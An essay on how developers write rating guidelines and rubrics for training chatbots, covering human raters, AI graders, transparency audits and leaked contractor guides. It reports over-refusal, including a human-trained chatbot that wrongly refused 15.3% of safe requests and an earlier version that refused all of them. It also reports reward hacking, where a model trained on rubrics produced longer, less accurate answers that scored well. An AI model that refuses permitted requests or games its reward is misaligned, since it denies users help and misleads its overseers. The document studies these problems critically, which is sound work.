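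*PLLuM* (2025) describes how the developers of a family of Polish language models divided the work differently. All raters went through a calibration phase with group debriefings on how to interpret the guidelines, and only those who agreed often enough with expert labels could continue. Prompts on controversial or toxic topics went only to raters affiliated with NASK, a Polish research institute, who had extra training in ethics and safety. So the raters most likely to face a conflict between helpfulness and harm were specially trained and close to the developers.

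Raters without a prescribed standard can be quite inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, people chose the reply they would prefer to receive. When ten of them repeated the task three days later, they preferred the same reply in only 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called a reply "much" better and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly" better. The sample is small and the task unusual, but the result suggests that some of the disagreement in the 2022 projects came from raters who would have chosen differently if they had repeated the task.

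It is harder to say how the largest companies' practices have changed. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on variation in human labels, cites an analysis showing that developers of major models virtually stopped reporting raters' backgrounds or training after 2022.

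## AI raters that apply written rubrics

An AI rater receives the guideline and the item together as text and returns a verdict. The developer has no rater backgrounds to report and no chat room to run. Anthropic's Constitutional AI already worked this way, but a broad principle, such as choosing the less harmful answer, leaves the model to decide what counts as harm. Later guidelines for AI raters leave much less to the model's judgment.

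### From labelling instructions to yes-or-no checks

OpenAI developed Rule-Based Rewards, published in 2024, partly because of problems with human raters. When people ranked answers to users who had mentioned self-harm, some favoured answers that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which does not help users in other countries. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues explain that raters with vague instructions may fall back on personal biases. The researchers noticed that the detailed rules and examples teams write to prevent this are also ideal for a language model that classifies text.

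Their method has five steps:

1. Write a policy that defines which requests are unsafe and how the chatbot should respond to each kind. It may comply, refuse briefly, or decline with sympathy.
2. Break the policy into 21 yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language".
3. Rank the combinations. If the chatbot should refuse, a polite refusal is ideal, a judgmental one is less good, and compliance is unacceptable.
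4. Have a grader model estimate the probability that each statement is true of a given answer.
5. Add these probabilities, suitably weighted, to the score from an ordinary reward model.

The total reward for an answer is therefore

*r* + *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … ,

where *r* comes from a reward model trained on people's judgements of helpfulness alone, each *p* is one of the grader's probabilities, and each *w* is a weight. A short program picks weights that make the totals reproduce the policy's ranking on a set of machine-written answers. This takes a few minutes on a laptop.

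DeepMind trained Sparrow's rule model on thousands of human-rated conversations. OpenAI's researchers, who also wrote the rules, labelled just 518 answers themselves and adjusted the grader's prompts to make its verdicts match theirs. The largest grader agreed with the researchers on 93.6% of labels and the smallest on 43.8%. The largest agreed with them much more often about threatening language (99.6%) than about whether an answer fully complied with a request (82.9%), which requires some judgement about what a complete answer is.

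Some of the rules settle contested choices. An answer loses marks for claiming human emotions, as in "I'm really bummed to hear you say that." But when a user mentions self-harm, the answer must include an empathetic apology, such as "I'm really sorry to hear that you're feeling this way." People could disagree about whether this apology also claims an emotion. The rules for these conversations also favour answers that encourage the user to seek help but list no resources. This discourages answers from giving the US hotline number, though it would presumably also count against an answer that listed helplines for several countries.

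The researchers then compared a chatbot trained this way with one trained on safety labels from experienced human raters. In a blind evaluation, the chatbot trained on human labels gave no unsafe answers but refused 15.3% of the requests it should have answered. The one trained with rules gave unsafe answers 2.7% of the time and wrongly refused 3.0% of the time.

This doesn't show that AI raters judge better than people. An earlier version of the human-trained chatbot had refused every safe request in the evaluation, because too few comparisons showed raters marking down a needless refusal. An imbalance like this comes from how a team collects labels, not from how well people judge, and the researchers patched the data before making the comparison. The evaluators were members of the research team and knew the policy well, so they measured how closely each chatbot followed it. Mu and colleagues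 assume that "relevant stakeholders" have already deliberated over the policy, and leave its design out of the paper.

### A separate rubric for every question

The same few rules can cover thousands of refusals, but they can't specify what a good answer about kidney stones should contain, so developers write a separate rubric for each question. Physicians wrote a rubric for each of the 5,000 medical conversations in OpenAI's HealthBench test, and an AI model checks each answer against the matching rubric.

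In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI used such rubrics for training. Having physicians and scientists write criteria for about 20,000 medical questions and as many science questions would have been expensive, so two OpenAI models wrote 7 to 20 criteria per question, working from a reference answer. The models also labeled each criterion, and the researchers gave each label a weight: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for a pitfall to avoid. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, graded the answers. In the simplest version, the reward is the total weight of the criteria an answer meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

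An invented rubric for the question about ibuprofen and wine shows how much depends on the weights. Authors A and B use the same four criteria but disagree about which is essential:

| Criterion | Answer that meets it | Weight (A) | Weight (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| States whether an ordinary dose is usually safe | Direct | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Names a warning sign | Direct | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Explains how the mix can cause harm | Pharmacist | 0.7 | 0.7 |
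| Recommends asking a pharmacist | Pharmacist | 0.3 | 1.0 |

Under A's weights, the direct answer earns 1.7/2.7, or 0.63, and the pharmacist answer earns 0.37. Under B's weights, the direct answer earns 0.37 and the pharmacist answer earns 0.63. Graders would easily agree on each of the four checks, whichever author they worked for.

In the version that worked best in Gunjal and colleagues' tests, the grader reads the whole rubric, with the labels but no numerical weights, and gives the answer a single rating from 1 to 10. This gives the grader more freedom to judge how much one missing essential point outweighs three optional ones.

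The researchers also tested whether it matters who writes the criteria. They trained models on 3,500 HealthBench questions and scored them on 1,000 others:

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 10, no rubric | 23.9% |
| AI-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| AI-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

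The AI-written rubrics did about as well as the physicians' when the AI had a reference answer to work from, and less well when it didn't. So expertise still mattered, but the reference answer could supply much of it. Whoever wrote that answer had already decided, for instance, whether to send the user to a pharmacist.

To check the graders against human preferences, the team made worse versions of answers that practitioners had approved. Rubrics helped graders of every size score the approved answer higher, and helped small graders most. This is a useful test of whether a grader notices flaws, but it doesn't cover contested choices like the one between the two ibuprofen answers, where neither is a damaged copy of the other.

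### When different models read the same guideline

In a later Scale AI project, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) compared three leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as graders. The models checked answers against automatically generated medical and science rubrics, and each gave the same verdict as the other two on 95% to 97% of the criteria.

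The three models appear to agree less with human experts than with each other. On a separate set of answers, they scored between 79 and 81 on macro-F1, which averages a grader's performance on "pass" and "fail" labels and reaches 100 for a perfect match. The two results use different data and measures, so they can't be compared precisely, and a score of about 80 is within the range of human experts' agreement with one another on HealthBench. Still, the models' agreement with each other is poor evidence that experts would agree with them.

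AI raters agree much less when the guideline is a set of broad principles. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three models the full text of OpenAI's Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave, and had them judge whether 5,000 answers complied with it. The questions were deliberately hard, each forcing a choice between two values. Pairs of models agreed on 68% to 77% of answers, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.42.

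In one case, a parent asked a chatbot for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and it supplied one. OpenAI's o3 judged the response compliant because the curriculum contained nothing false, while Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet judged it noncompliant because leaving out well-established science made the curriculum inaccurate. No model was consistently the strictest. The researchers checked such disagreements and attributed most of them to different readings of the document rather than to oversights.

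The choice of grader also affects the system it trains. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained one small model five times with the same rubrics but a different grader each time. HealthBench scores ranged from 0.296 to 0.339, compared with 0.257 before training. On a science test, where the researchers averaged five training runs per grader, scores ranged from 0.345 to 0.406. With one grader, 97% of the trained model's answers reached 4,000 characters, while with another only 16% did. Some of these differences may reflect how competent the graders were, but a preference for long answers comes from the grader, since all five had the same rubrics.

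Liu and colleagues got their best medical results by pairing graders and ignoring the roughly 5% of answers on which the two differed most. This beat using the better grader alone, while averaging the two graders' ratings did not. NVIDIA's team had similarly dropped outlying human ratings. In both cases the trained model learns least from the answers on which raters differ most, whether they differ because of noise or because the question is contested.

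### One panel, two sets of instructions

Mahmoud and colleagues also found that the same three graders could reach opposite verdicts under different instructions. They compared a model before and after training on medical rubrics. The graders preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when given the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% without them. Training had made the answers more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate.

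The researchers call the second kind of judging "rubric-free", but those graders also had written instructions. They were told to score five qualities, including conciseness, and to pay special attention to factual errors. The experiment therefore compares two guidelines more than it compares a guideline with none. The trained model won under the guideline it was trained on and lost under the other. Most people would probably agree with the second guideline here, given the extra errors, but the graders followed whichever guideline they were given.

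### Rival definitions of toxicity

In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026), Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez studied how AI raters respond to definitions by testing nine models on five datasets of social media posts, game chat, news comments and forum comments. Each dataset came with labels and its own definition of toxic, hateful or offensive text. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (2026), by the same researchers, gives the example of a player telling another, "you are awful at this". That might count as toxic under a definition written for games, but not under a definition of hate speech, because it doesn't target a protected group.

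The models first labelled 1,000 texts from each dataset using prompts that gave only the name of the task. The researchers then added definitions, examples or both, which corrected only 34.8% of the models' initial errors. The models also reported their confidence, and their most confident errors were the hardest to correct. The expanded prompts corrected 51.8% of errors made with 60% to 70% confidence, but only 20.8% of those made with more than 90%.

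The error counts in the paper suggest that the 34.8% pools eight prompts, five of which used a definition from the wrong dataset. If so, that figure may understate how much the right definition helps. But a sequence of three prompts that added examples, then the right definition, then a request to reconsider corrected only 18.7% of errors. The right definition raised average accuracy only from 80.3% to 82.0%, since new instructions also turn some correct answers into wrong ones.

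One explanation is that a model has already learned a concept of toxicity from its training and partly keeps to it. Casanova and colleagues asked each model to explain in its own words what makes text toxic, then measured how similar the explanation was to each dataset's definition. Models whose explanations were closer to a dataset's definition tended to label that dataset more accurately (a correlation of 0.41 after allowing for differences between datasets). Models that could reproduce more of a dataset's text from memory did not tend to label it more accurately. This is only a correlation, and faulty labels in the datasets may explain part of the shortfall in accuracy.

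Guidelines may help more with technical categories. Kim and colleagues found that models labelled diseases and chemicals in medical abstracts better when given the guidelines originally written for human annotators, and that reasoning models did better than others. Most of the models in the toxicity study date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may also follow definitions more closely.

The researchers then gave the models definitions from other datasets. Narrow definitions, which require an attack on a group, led the models to label too few texts as toxic, by about 7 to 12 percentage points, while broad ones, which include rude or discouraging remarks, led them to label too many, by about 9 to 13 points. The models' stated confidence barely changed, averaging 87.0% with no definition, 88.1% with the right one, and between 85.0% and 90.6% with the wrong ones.

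The models both followed the definitions and resisted correction. These findings are compatible because a new definition can change the verdict on borderline texts without changing the confident verdicts. The borrowed definitions changed between 9% and 23% of the labels the models produced when they were given only the name of the task.

In this experiment, each model judged the same texts under competing definitions, with nothing else changed, which comes close to the missing test of rival guidelines. Unlike people, the models could not remember their earlier answers, because each prompt started afresh. Their labels shifted to match the definition they were given, and they were about equally confident under each one.

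The study by Casanova and colleagues can't show whether rival definitions produce equally high kappas, because it scored labels against each dataset's answers and did not report how often the models agreed with one another. A rater's confidence is not a measure of agreement between raters. The definitions also differed in length, detail and coverage, whereas "harmless first" and "helpful first" are opposite instructions.

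The result also cannot be applied to people without more evidence. Developers train models to follow instructions, while people skim, forget, and sometimes object to them. In Wessel and colleagues' media study, definitions generally changed models' ratings more than people's, so a rule that reliably changes a model's labels might change a person's much less. People could also differ from one another in ways that copies of a model do not.

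### What agreement between copies can show

Suppose a developer runs ten copies of one model, with the same settings and prompt, on the 40 contested pairs from the earlier example. The copies will give nearly identical labels, so kappa would be close to 1 under either "harmless first" or "helpful first". Im's AI judge of customer-service conversations was about as consistent, though its verdicts were often wrong.

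Copies of the same model would have an agreement score close to 1 even without a written rule, because they are copies. When people agree strongly on contested items, something must have brought their answers together, and a written rule is a likely cause. Agreement among copies can't even show that the guideline is clear, since every copy would interpret an ambiguous sentence the same way.

A standard formula from statistics puts a number on the problem. If *n* raters are equally accurate, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, averaging their ratings is as informative as averaging those of

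*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent raters. Ten people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 3.6 independent raters. Ten copies with a correlation of 0.95 are worth 1.05.

Using models from different companies helps, but probably less than it appears to, because they learn from much of the same public text and may share blind spots. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the mistakes of a weak grader with those of a much stronger one, both used in training. The weak grader wrongly gave credit about seven times as often, but both graders made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions. For example, both often passed an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion.

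When a model applies the guideline, its judgement on a contested pair depends on the rubric and its weights, which someone chose or told a model to write. Where the rubric leaves something open, the judgement depends on what the grader learned before it saw the rubric. Human raters can still influence the result indirectly, because earlier raters' preferences may have shaped the grader and OpenAI's method adds a reward model trained on people's choices, but no rater judges the contested pair itself. Mu and colleagues warn that moving safety feedback from people to models reduces human supervision and may magnify the models' biases. They suggest checking for bias and combining the method with human data.

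### The advantages of a written rubric

Outsiders can challenge a rubric more easily than thousands of choices by a crowd, because they can read each line of the rubric but not the crowd's reasons. OpenAI published its grading prompts, its 518 labelled answers and the code for fitting the weights, so a critic can find the rule about listing resources and argue against it. When the policy changes, the developer can rewrite a rule and refit the weights without hiring anyone.

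A developer can also test a rubric by changing it and grading the same answers again, which takes minutes. Before any large labelling job, Casanova and colleagues recommend trying several plausible definitions and checking whether the model's concept matches the intended one. Zhang and colleagues propose using disagreements between models to find rubric passages that need clearer wording or more examples. This makes disagreement useful again, provided the developer doesn't simply reword the passage until the models agree.

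Rubrics get harder to inspect as their number grows. Rubrics for 20,000 medical questions, with 7 to 20 criteria each, contain between 140,000 and 400,000 criteria, too many to read one by one. Sampling can still find problems. Mahmoud and colleagues had a model sort 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight was for including something in the answer, and only 8.6% was for being correct or leaving something out. This may explain why the model they trained wrote longer answers with more mistakes.

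The grader model needs a version number as well as the rubric. A developer who keeps every criterion but replaces the grader may end up with a noticeably different chatbot, as Liu and colleagues found with five graders. To repeat or audit an old result, an outsider would need the rubric, the weights, the prompt and the same grader model. What that model learned earlier is much harder to inspect than a list of criteria.

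## What is publicly known about the guidelines companies use

Outsiders rarely see the rubric, weights and grader behind a commercial chatbot. They learn about the instructions companies now give raters mainly from audits of company disclosures, internal documents that reached journalists, and the general descriptions of good behaviour that OpenAI and Anthropic publish.

### How an index scores rater instructions

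The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities started in 2023, scores AI developers on 100 questions about what they make public. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), scored 13 companies.

One of the questions is what instructions a developer provides for each of its five largest sources of human-generated data, which can include comparisons by paid raters. An adequate answer earns one point. If a vendor manages the raters, the developer has to disclose only what it told the vendor, so it could earn the point without publishing the document that raters read.

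The entries for four of the companies show how little the point can mean:

| Company and model | Score | Answer on instructions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | 0 | "Not disclosed" |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 0 | Statements about vendors and working conditions |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | 1 | A one-paragraph summary |
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 1 | No new human-generated data, so no instructions |

OpenAI submitted its own answers, according to Stanford CRFM (2025), the research centre that hosts the index. In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, the company gives the same two-word answer to nearly every question about where its training data came from. A zero means only that OpenAI didn't publish guidelines for this model, not that it has none or that they are bad.

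The index's researchers drafted Anthropic's entry themselves. They knew that Anthropic had described its rater instructions in earlier research, but Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives no credit for this because it was unclear whether the company still used those instructions. That decision seems right. The 2022 instructions for InstructGPT are equally poor evidence of how raters judged o3.

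Writer, which sells AI systems to businesses, disclosed that its raters used a "structured evaluation rubric" to rank outputs by helpfulness, factual accuracy and fit with the user's intent, according to Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report*. But the company didn't include the rubric or explain what raters should do when the criteria conflict, so a reader can't tell which answer about ibuprofen and wine they would have had to choose. Writer also gave raters feedback on early rounds "to calibrate their judgments". Krippendorff warned that this kind of coaching can inflate agreement, and the entry contains no agreement scores from before or after it.

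IBM earned its point because it had acquired no new human-generated data. But Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* records that IBM used an AI model to score training examples on measures such as difficulty and response quality. Those scores depend on some standard, whether IBM wrote it into a prompt or the model had learned it earlier. The index's two questions about synthetic data ask which models produced the data and for what purpose, but not what instructions those models received. A company that replaces its human raters with AI raters could therefore score better on this part of the index while keeping its rubrics private.

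Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average overall score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025. The researchers changed the questions, made several of them stricter and scored a different group of companies, so the drop doesn't measure how much more secretive the companies became. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%, which points towards less openness.

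### Researchers often leave the guideline out too

Academic papers have a similar gap, even though their authors usually have less to lose by publishing. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (Geiger, Yu and colleagues, 2019) checked whether papers that trained classifiers on Twitter data reported basic facts about the labelling, including what instructions the labellers received, and found that reporting varied widely. A 2021 follow-up extended the audit to other fields.

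*Defining and Detecting Vulnerability in Human Evaluation Guidelines* (Ruan, Wang and Wan, 2024) examined recent conference papers in which people had judged machine-written text. Only 29.84% of the papers released their guidelines, and 77.09% of the released guidelines had at least one flaw, such as an ambiguous definition or missing advice on edge cases. The judgments were mostly used to test systems rather than to train them. Still, researchers who knew that others would read their guidelines often wrote flawed ones, which is a reason not to assume that unpublished company guidelines are clear.

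Developers of open models do not disclose much more about their human preference data. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. He considers NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets the largest recent releases. One of them, HelpSteer3, came with its rater guideline.

Others don't do it partly because the data is expensive and hard to buy. Lambert's example of a small contract is about $500,000. Many new teams use AI feedback or a ready-made reward model instead. They then depend on contested choices that somebody else made, perhaps in a guideline they have never read.

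### What Project Lily's reviewers reward

In September 2026 the news site 404 Media reported on instruction guides for contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, describes hundreds of contractors who read a real user's prompt, summarize what they think the user wants, and then rate and critique several answers. The ratings run from one to seven, according to International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*.

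Reviewers' summaries of the request could make their disagreements easier to understand. If two reviewers give the same answer a two and a six, OpenAI can compare their summaries to check whether they understood the request differently. If the summaries match, the disagreement must be about the answer, or one reviewer made a mistake.

One of the guides describes an excellent answer as helpful, accurate, suited to what the user intended, and "clear, natural and appropriately warm" in style. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* reports that reviewers mark answers down for flattery, a patronising tone, too many emojis and "AI-speak". They also penalise claims of personal experience, such as "I know what that's like", though ChatGPT may say "I found some information".

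This last rule settles a question on which people disagree. Suppose a user writes that their father has just died, and one answer begins, "I know what that's like." Some people would find this comforting and others dishonest. A reviewer guided only by the word "warm" could defend a high or a low rating, but the rule requires a lower one. DeepMind made much the same choice for Sparrow, with its rule against claiming feelings.

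In lawsuits, plaintiffs partly blame an earlier, overly flattering ChatGPT model for several suicides, so OpenAI's rule against flattery is easy to defend. The same concern less clearly applies to an isolated expression of sympathy, and the published accounts don't include OpenAI's own explanation.

The reviewers flag obvious mistakes but don't otherwise check facts, so an answer with a subtle error could get a high rating for being clear and warm. Tom's Hardware infers that other teams probably check accuracy separately. If so, the Project Lily guides contain only part of the standard, and outsiders can't tell how much weight OpenAI gives this part in training.

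### Rules that keep changing

One reviewer complained that the guidelines kept changing and often contradicted themselves. This is one person's account, and some change is normal while a team refines a guideline. A reviewer might be equally annoyed by a change that clarifies a confusing sentence and one that reverses a policy.

The two kinds of change affect training very differently. In the earlier example with 40 contested pairs, raters followed a "harmless first" rule 95% of the time. Suppose a developer switches to "helpful first" halfway through the project, and raters follow the new rule at the same rate. Raters working at the same time still agree on 96.2% of all pairs, so a weekly agreement score wouldn't change. But if the developer pools the labels, the harmless answer wins 95% of the contested comparisons from the first half and 5% from the second, an average of 50%. The reward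 model then fits the labels best by scoring the two answers equally, which neither version of the guideline called for.

A developer can avoid this by recording which version of the guideline each rater used and discarding or relabelling the older data. OpenAI may well do so, but the public accounts of Project Lily don't show whether it does, and they don't include agreement scores.

OpenAI told 404 Media that it filters personal information out of conversations before contractors see them, and acknowledged that the filter can miss some details. When 404 Media asked whether OpenAI had ever explicitly told users that contractors might read their prompts, the company didn't answer directly. After publication, it pointed to a page on its website where it mentions that humans may review content to "improve model performance". Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review.

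The coverage also focused on privacy, which is understandable when strangers are reading people's conversations. But the ratings shape answers even for users whose chats no reviewer read.

### The Surge AI safety guidance

Surge AI is a vendor that hires raters through a subsidiary, DataAnnotation.Tech, and its clients include Google and OpenAI. In July 2025 the business magazine Inc. reported in *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* that Surge had left an 83-page guide to safety labelling in a public Google document. According to Inc., the guide includes rules on medical advice, violence, hate speech, sexual content and other subjects.

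Under the guide's rule on medicine, a chatbot must never give medical advice. It should say that it can't and tell the user to consult a healthcare professional. The direct answer about ibuprofen and wine clearly fails. The pharmacist answer might also fail, because it explains what alcohol and ibuprofen do to the stomach before referring the user to someone else. A bare refusal would be the safest response under this rule.

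Other companies have decided this differently. DeepMind's rule for Sparrow allowed general questions about medicine. A chatbot that answered every question in OpenAI's HealthBench test with a disclaimer would presumably do badly, so a rater could follow Surge's rule perfectly and still produce labels that train a model to fail the test.

For some requests, the rule depends on how the user phrases the question. A chatbot should refuse if asked "how do I break into an office building?" but may give a general explanation if asked how people do it. Thomas le Bonniec, a researcher on digital labour who spoke to Inc., argues that raters are in a difficult position because they have to tell curiosity from dangerous intent. A rule about phrasing makes their job easier because two raters can readily agree on whether a user wrote "I" or "people". But the wording is weak evidence of what the user plans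 to do, so the resulting labels can be reliable without being valid measures of intent.

The guide's introduction says that most of the changes allow chatbots to do more than before, and that a rater who keeps marking things as unsafe while personally thinking they are fine "may well be misreading the rules or overthinking it". Raters are therefore supposed to apply Surge's rules and to use their own opinions to check whether they have understood them.

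The passage Inc. quotes gives raters who think an answer is fine a reason to reconsider an "unsafe" label, but offers no matching advice to raters who find an answer alarming and see that the rules allow it. Raters who follow this advice will correct some excessive caution but not excessive permissiveness, so the dataset will contain more "safe" labels. Surge evidently wanted fewer refusals, so the asymmetry may have been deliberate.

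Short extracts from a guide are easy to over-interpret. One line has raters mark claims of "AI taking over the world" as unrelated to safety. Inc. takes this to mean that superintelligent AI isn't a cause for concern, and le Bonniec sees in it a belief that technology solves problems. The line's author may have held these views, but the line is an instruction for sorting text, and someone very worried about AI takeover could agree that a chatbot does no harm by discussing it.

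Surge told Inc. that the document was "several years old" and "purely for our internal research", and that its examples were intentionally provocative. It took the document down after Inc. contacted the company. The document was dated 16 July 2024, only a year before the article, though Surge may have written the first version much earlier. The text addresses workers who label chatbot answers, but workers do that for research projects too, so the claim about internal research is harder to assess.

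The guide also doesn't show which chatbots it affected. Futurism's summary of the story gives Anthropic's Claude as an example of a model that Surge's contractors help train, but that doesn't show that anyone used this guide for Claude.

A different Surge document did concern Claude. beSpacific's *Here's the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic's AI* reports that Business Insider obtained a spreadsheet listing websites that Surge's workers could and couldn't use while fine-tuning Anthropic's models. Workers could use Bloomberg and the *New England Journal of Medicine* but not the *New York Times* or Reddit. Anthropic said that it hadn't known about the spreadsheet and that a vendor had created it "without our involvement".

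If that is right, a complete answer to the transparency index's question would not have revealed the list, because Anthropic could only have disclosed the instructions it gave to Surge. Auditors of developers also need to ask for the vendor's version, and developers should want to see it too, since their own instructions may not include everything the vendor tells raters.

### Published descriptions of good behaviour

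In May 2024, OpenAI published the first version of its *Model Spec* (2024), a document on how its models should behave. The company said it intended researchers and data labellers to use the document as guidelines when creating data for RLHF. It had not yet used the document this way, but had based parts of it on material already used for RLHF, so parts of the published text are close to a rater guideline.

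OpenAI had put its *Model Spec* (2025) in the public domain by the October 2025 version. The company says it aims to be more open about how it shapes its models' behaviour and to invite public discussion of how to improve it. Anthropic's constitution is used more directly in rating. When Anthropic released the January 2026 version, it explained that Claude uses the text to produce training data, including rankings of possible answers.

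These documents are useful to critics because anyone can quote a sentence, argue that it is wrong, and check whether the next version is different. They also cover far more subjects than the few extracts that have leaked from rater guides.

But raters who had read only the Model Spec would still disagree about hard cases, as the AI models in Zhang and colleagues' study did. The label then has to come from something other than the published text, such as a more detailed guide, a conversation with a supervisor or the rater's own opinion.

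The transparency index treats the two kinds of document separately. It has one question about which model behaviours a developer permits or prohibits and another about instructions for human-generated data. A published behaviour document can help to answer the former, but someone who wants to know how a rule turned into training labels would also need the following:

| Missing material | What outsiders could learn from it |
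|---|---|
| Working instructions | Which answer raters must choose when two principles conflict |
| Worked examples | How the developer interprets words such as "warm" |
| Dated revisions | Which rule was in force when a rater gave a label |
| Agreement before and after a revision | Whether raters became more consistent |

OpenAI publishes dated versions of its Model Spec, so people can track changes to it, but they can't do the same for the guides OpenAI's contractors use, which one reviewer says change often. OpenAI could leave a sentence about tone in the Model Spec as it is and tell raters to apply it differently, and the chatbot's style would change with no visible change in policy.

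To show whether a revision to the guidelines had cleared up confusion or settled a contested choice, a developer would have to publish both agreement scores and a sample of the answers raters would have chosen for themselves.

### Are there good reasons for secrecy?

One reason for keeping instructions confidential is that people might game them. OpenAI forbids contractors to use AI for their ratings, and Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several had lost their jobs for doing so. Contractors who audit other people's work must not explain why they suspect someone of using AI, because the explanation would make AI use easier to hide. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* describes this rule and some of the signs auditors look for, such as repetitive phrasing and unusually fast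 work.

It makes sense to hide those signs from raters, just as a teacher hides the answers to a test. But raters need the criteria for a good chatbot answer to do their jobs, so the people best placed to game those criteria have already read them. Some OpenAI projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors, according to one of the leaked documents.

Keeping a guideline secret also doesn't make raters care about the work. Another contractor, who had trained models for several companies, admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. A developer can catch some of these ratings by comparing them with other raters' answers or with gold labels, whether or not the guideline is public.

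Misuse is a more serious concern for some parts of a guideline. A would-be burglar who read Surge's guide would learn to ask how "people" break into buildings. Publishing this does fairly little harm, since anyone could discover it by trying two versions of the question, and the chatbot is only supposed to give a general explanation. A detailed list of borderline examples about weapons or cyberattacks could help an attacker much more, and a developer would be right to withhold it.

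Developers could release the rules and priorities in their guidelines while removing the examples that would help someone evade them. Knowing that ChatGPT shouldn't claim to have been a chef, or that raters must prefer a referral to direct medical advice, doesn't help anyone cause harm. DeepMind published all 23 of Sparrow's rules, and OpenAI published its grading prompts for Rule-Based Rewards, which cover unsafe requests.

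Anthropic says it withholds details about its human-generated data "to protect competitive advantages". A good guideline can take many rounds of testing, and a competitor who copied it would skip some of that testing. Lambert thinks companies probably waste millions of dollars on preference data that never improves a final model, so knowing what data to ask for has commercial value.

But guidelines are hard to keep from competitors. Surge works for several leading developers, and contractors move between projects for different companies, so a determined rival can learn about a guideline more easily than the public can. The commercial argument for secrecy is also much stronger for the full set of examples and the finished labels than for a line such as "put harmlessness first". Developers could publish a model's guideline once the model is obsolete, when rivals would gain less from it.

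Vendor contracts are another obstacle. Lambert warns that the default terms often prohibit the buyer from releasing what it has bought. A small team may have to accept this, but large developers have more bargaining power. NVIDIA released the HelpSteer3 comparisons even though it had bought them from vendors. IBM's entry in the transparency index also suggests that terms vary, since IBM disclosed how it paid three suppliers of licensed data and cited a contractual ban only for a fourth.

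The index already allows for such bans in its question about how developers pay for licensed data. A company can earn that point by stating that its contract forbids disclosure. Anthropic didn't earn it because it cited competition, not a contract. If the question about instructions worked the same way, readers could at least tell a developer that isn't allowed to publish its guideline from one that prefers not to.

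Much of what the public currently knows depends on contractors who take a personal risk by talking. 404 Media gave anonymity to three of the people it interviewed about OpenAI's projects because they were not allowed to speak to the press. Contractors can describe their tasks and the rules they were given at the time, but they are unlikely to know whether OpenAI used their ratings or how it combined them with other data.

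## Whether guideline authors replace raters as the evaluator

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI wrote that InstructGPT had learned the preferences of its raters, and added that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They gave as reasons that they had written the raters' instructions and answered their questions in the chat room. OpenAI's blog post on the same work, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), also mentions direct feedback on specific examples and informal conversations.

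The researchers didn't measure how much they and the raters each contributed to the result. But their statement suggests that once a guideline is detailed enough, its authors become the reference evaluator, the people whose approval defines a good output. Raters would then apply the authors' judgment and add little of their own.

### Three roles for a rater

Coyne distinguishes three roles that a rater's judgement can play. It can extend the designers' judgement to cases they have no time to decide. It can be evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or it can carry authority, because the rater belongs to a group that represents the public. Each role calls for a different question, as these adaptations of Coyne's examples show:

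| Role | Question about the two ibuprofen answers | Is high agreement a goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | "Which answer best fits company policy?" | Yes |
| Evidence about facts | "Given what you know, is an ordinary dose safe here?" | Yes |
| Evidence about preferences | "Which answer would most people want?" | No |
| Authority | "As a representative of the public, which answer should the chatbot give?" | No |

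Agreement is a sensible goal when raters are all trying to match an external standard, such as a policy or a medical fact. If they are there to represent public opinion, a 60–40 split may be the correct result, and a developer who retrains the 40% until they agree is no longer measuring public opinion. Checking raters against the designers' own labels makes sense only when the raters' job is to extend the designers' judgment to more outputs.

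For raters to have authority, Coyne also requires that they be a random or representative sample of the population and that the developer agree to be bound by their decisions. This is why Coyne calls a mixture of authority and extension "flatly inconsistent". When designers select raters who agree with them, train those raters on worked examples and overrule them when they deviate, they remove the independence that would give the raters authority.

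One could compare raters to jurors, who follow a judge's instructions on the law and still have authority over the verdict. That authority covers only what the instructions leave open, and it doesn't extend to writing the law.

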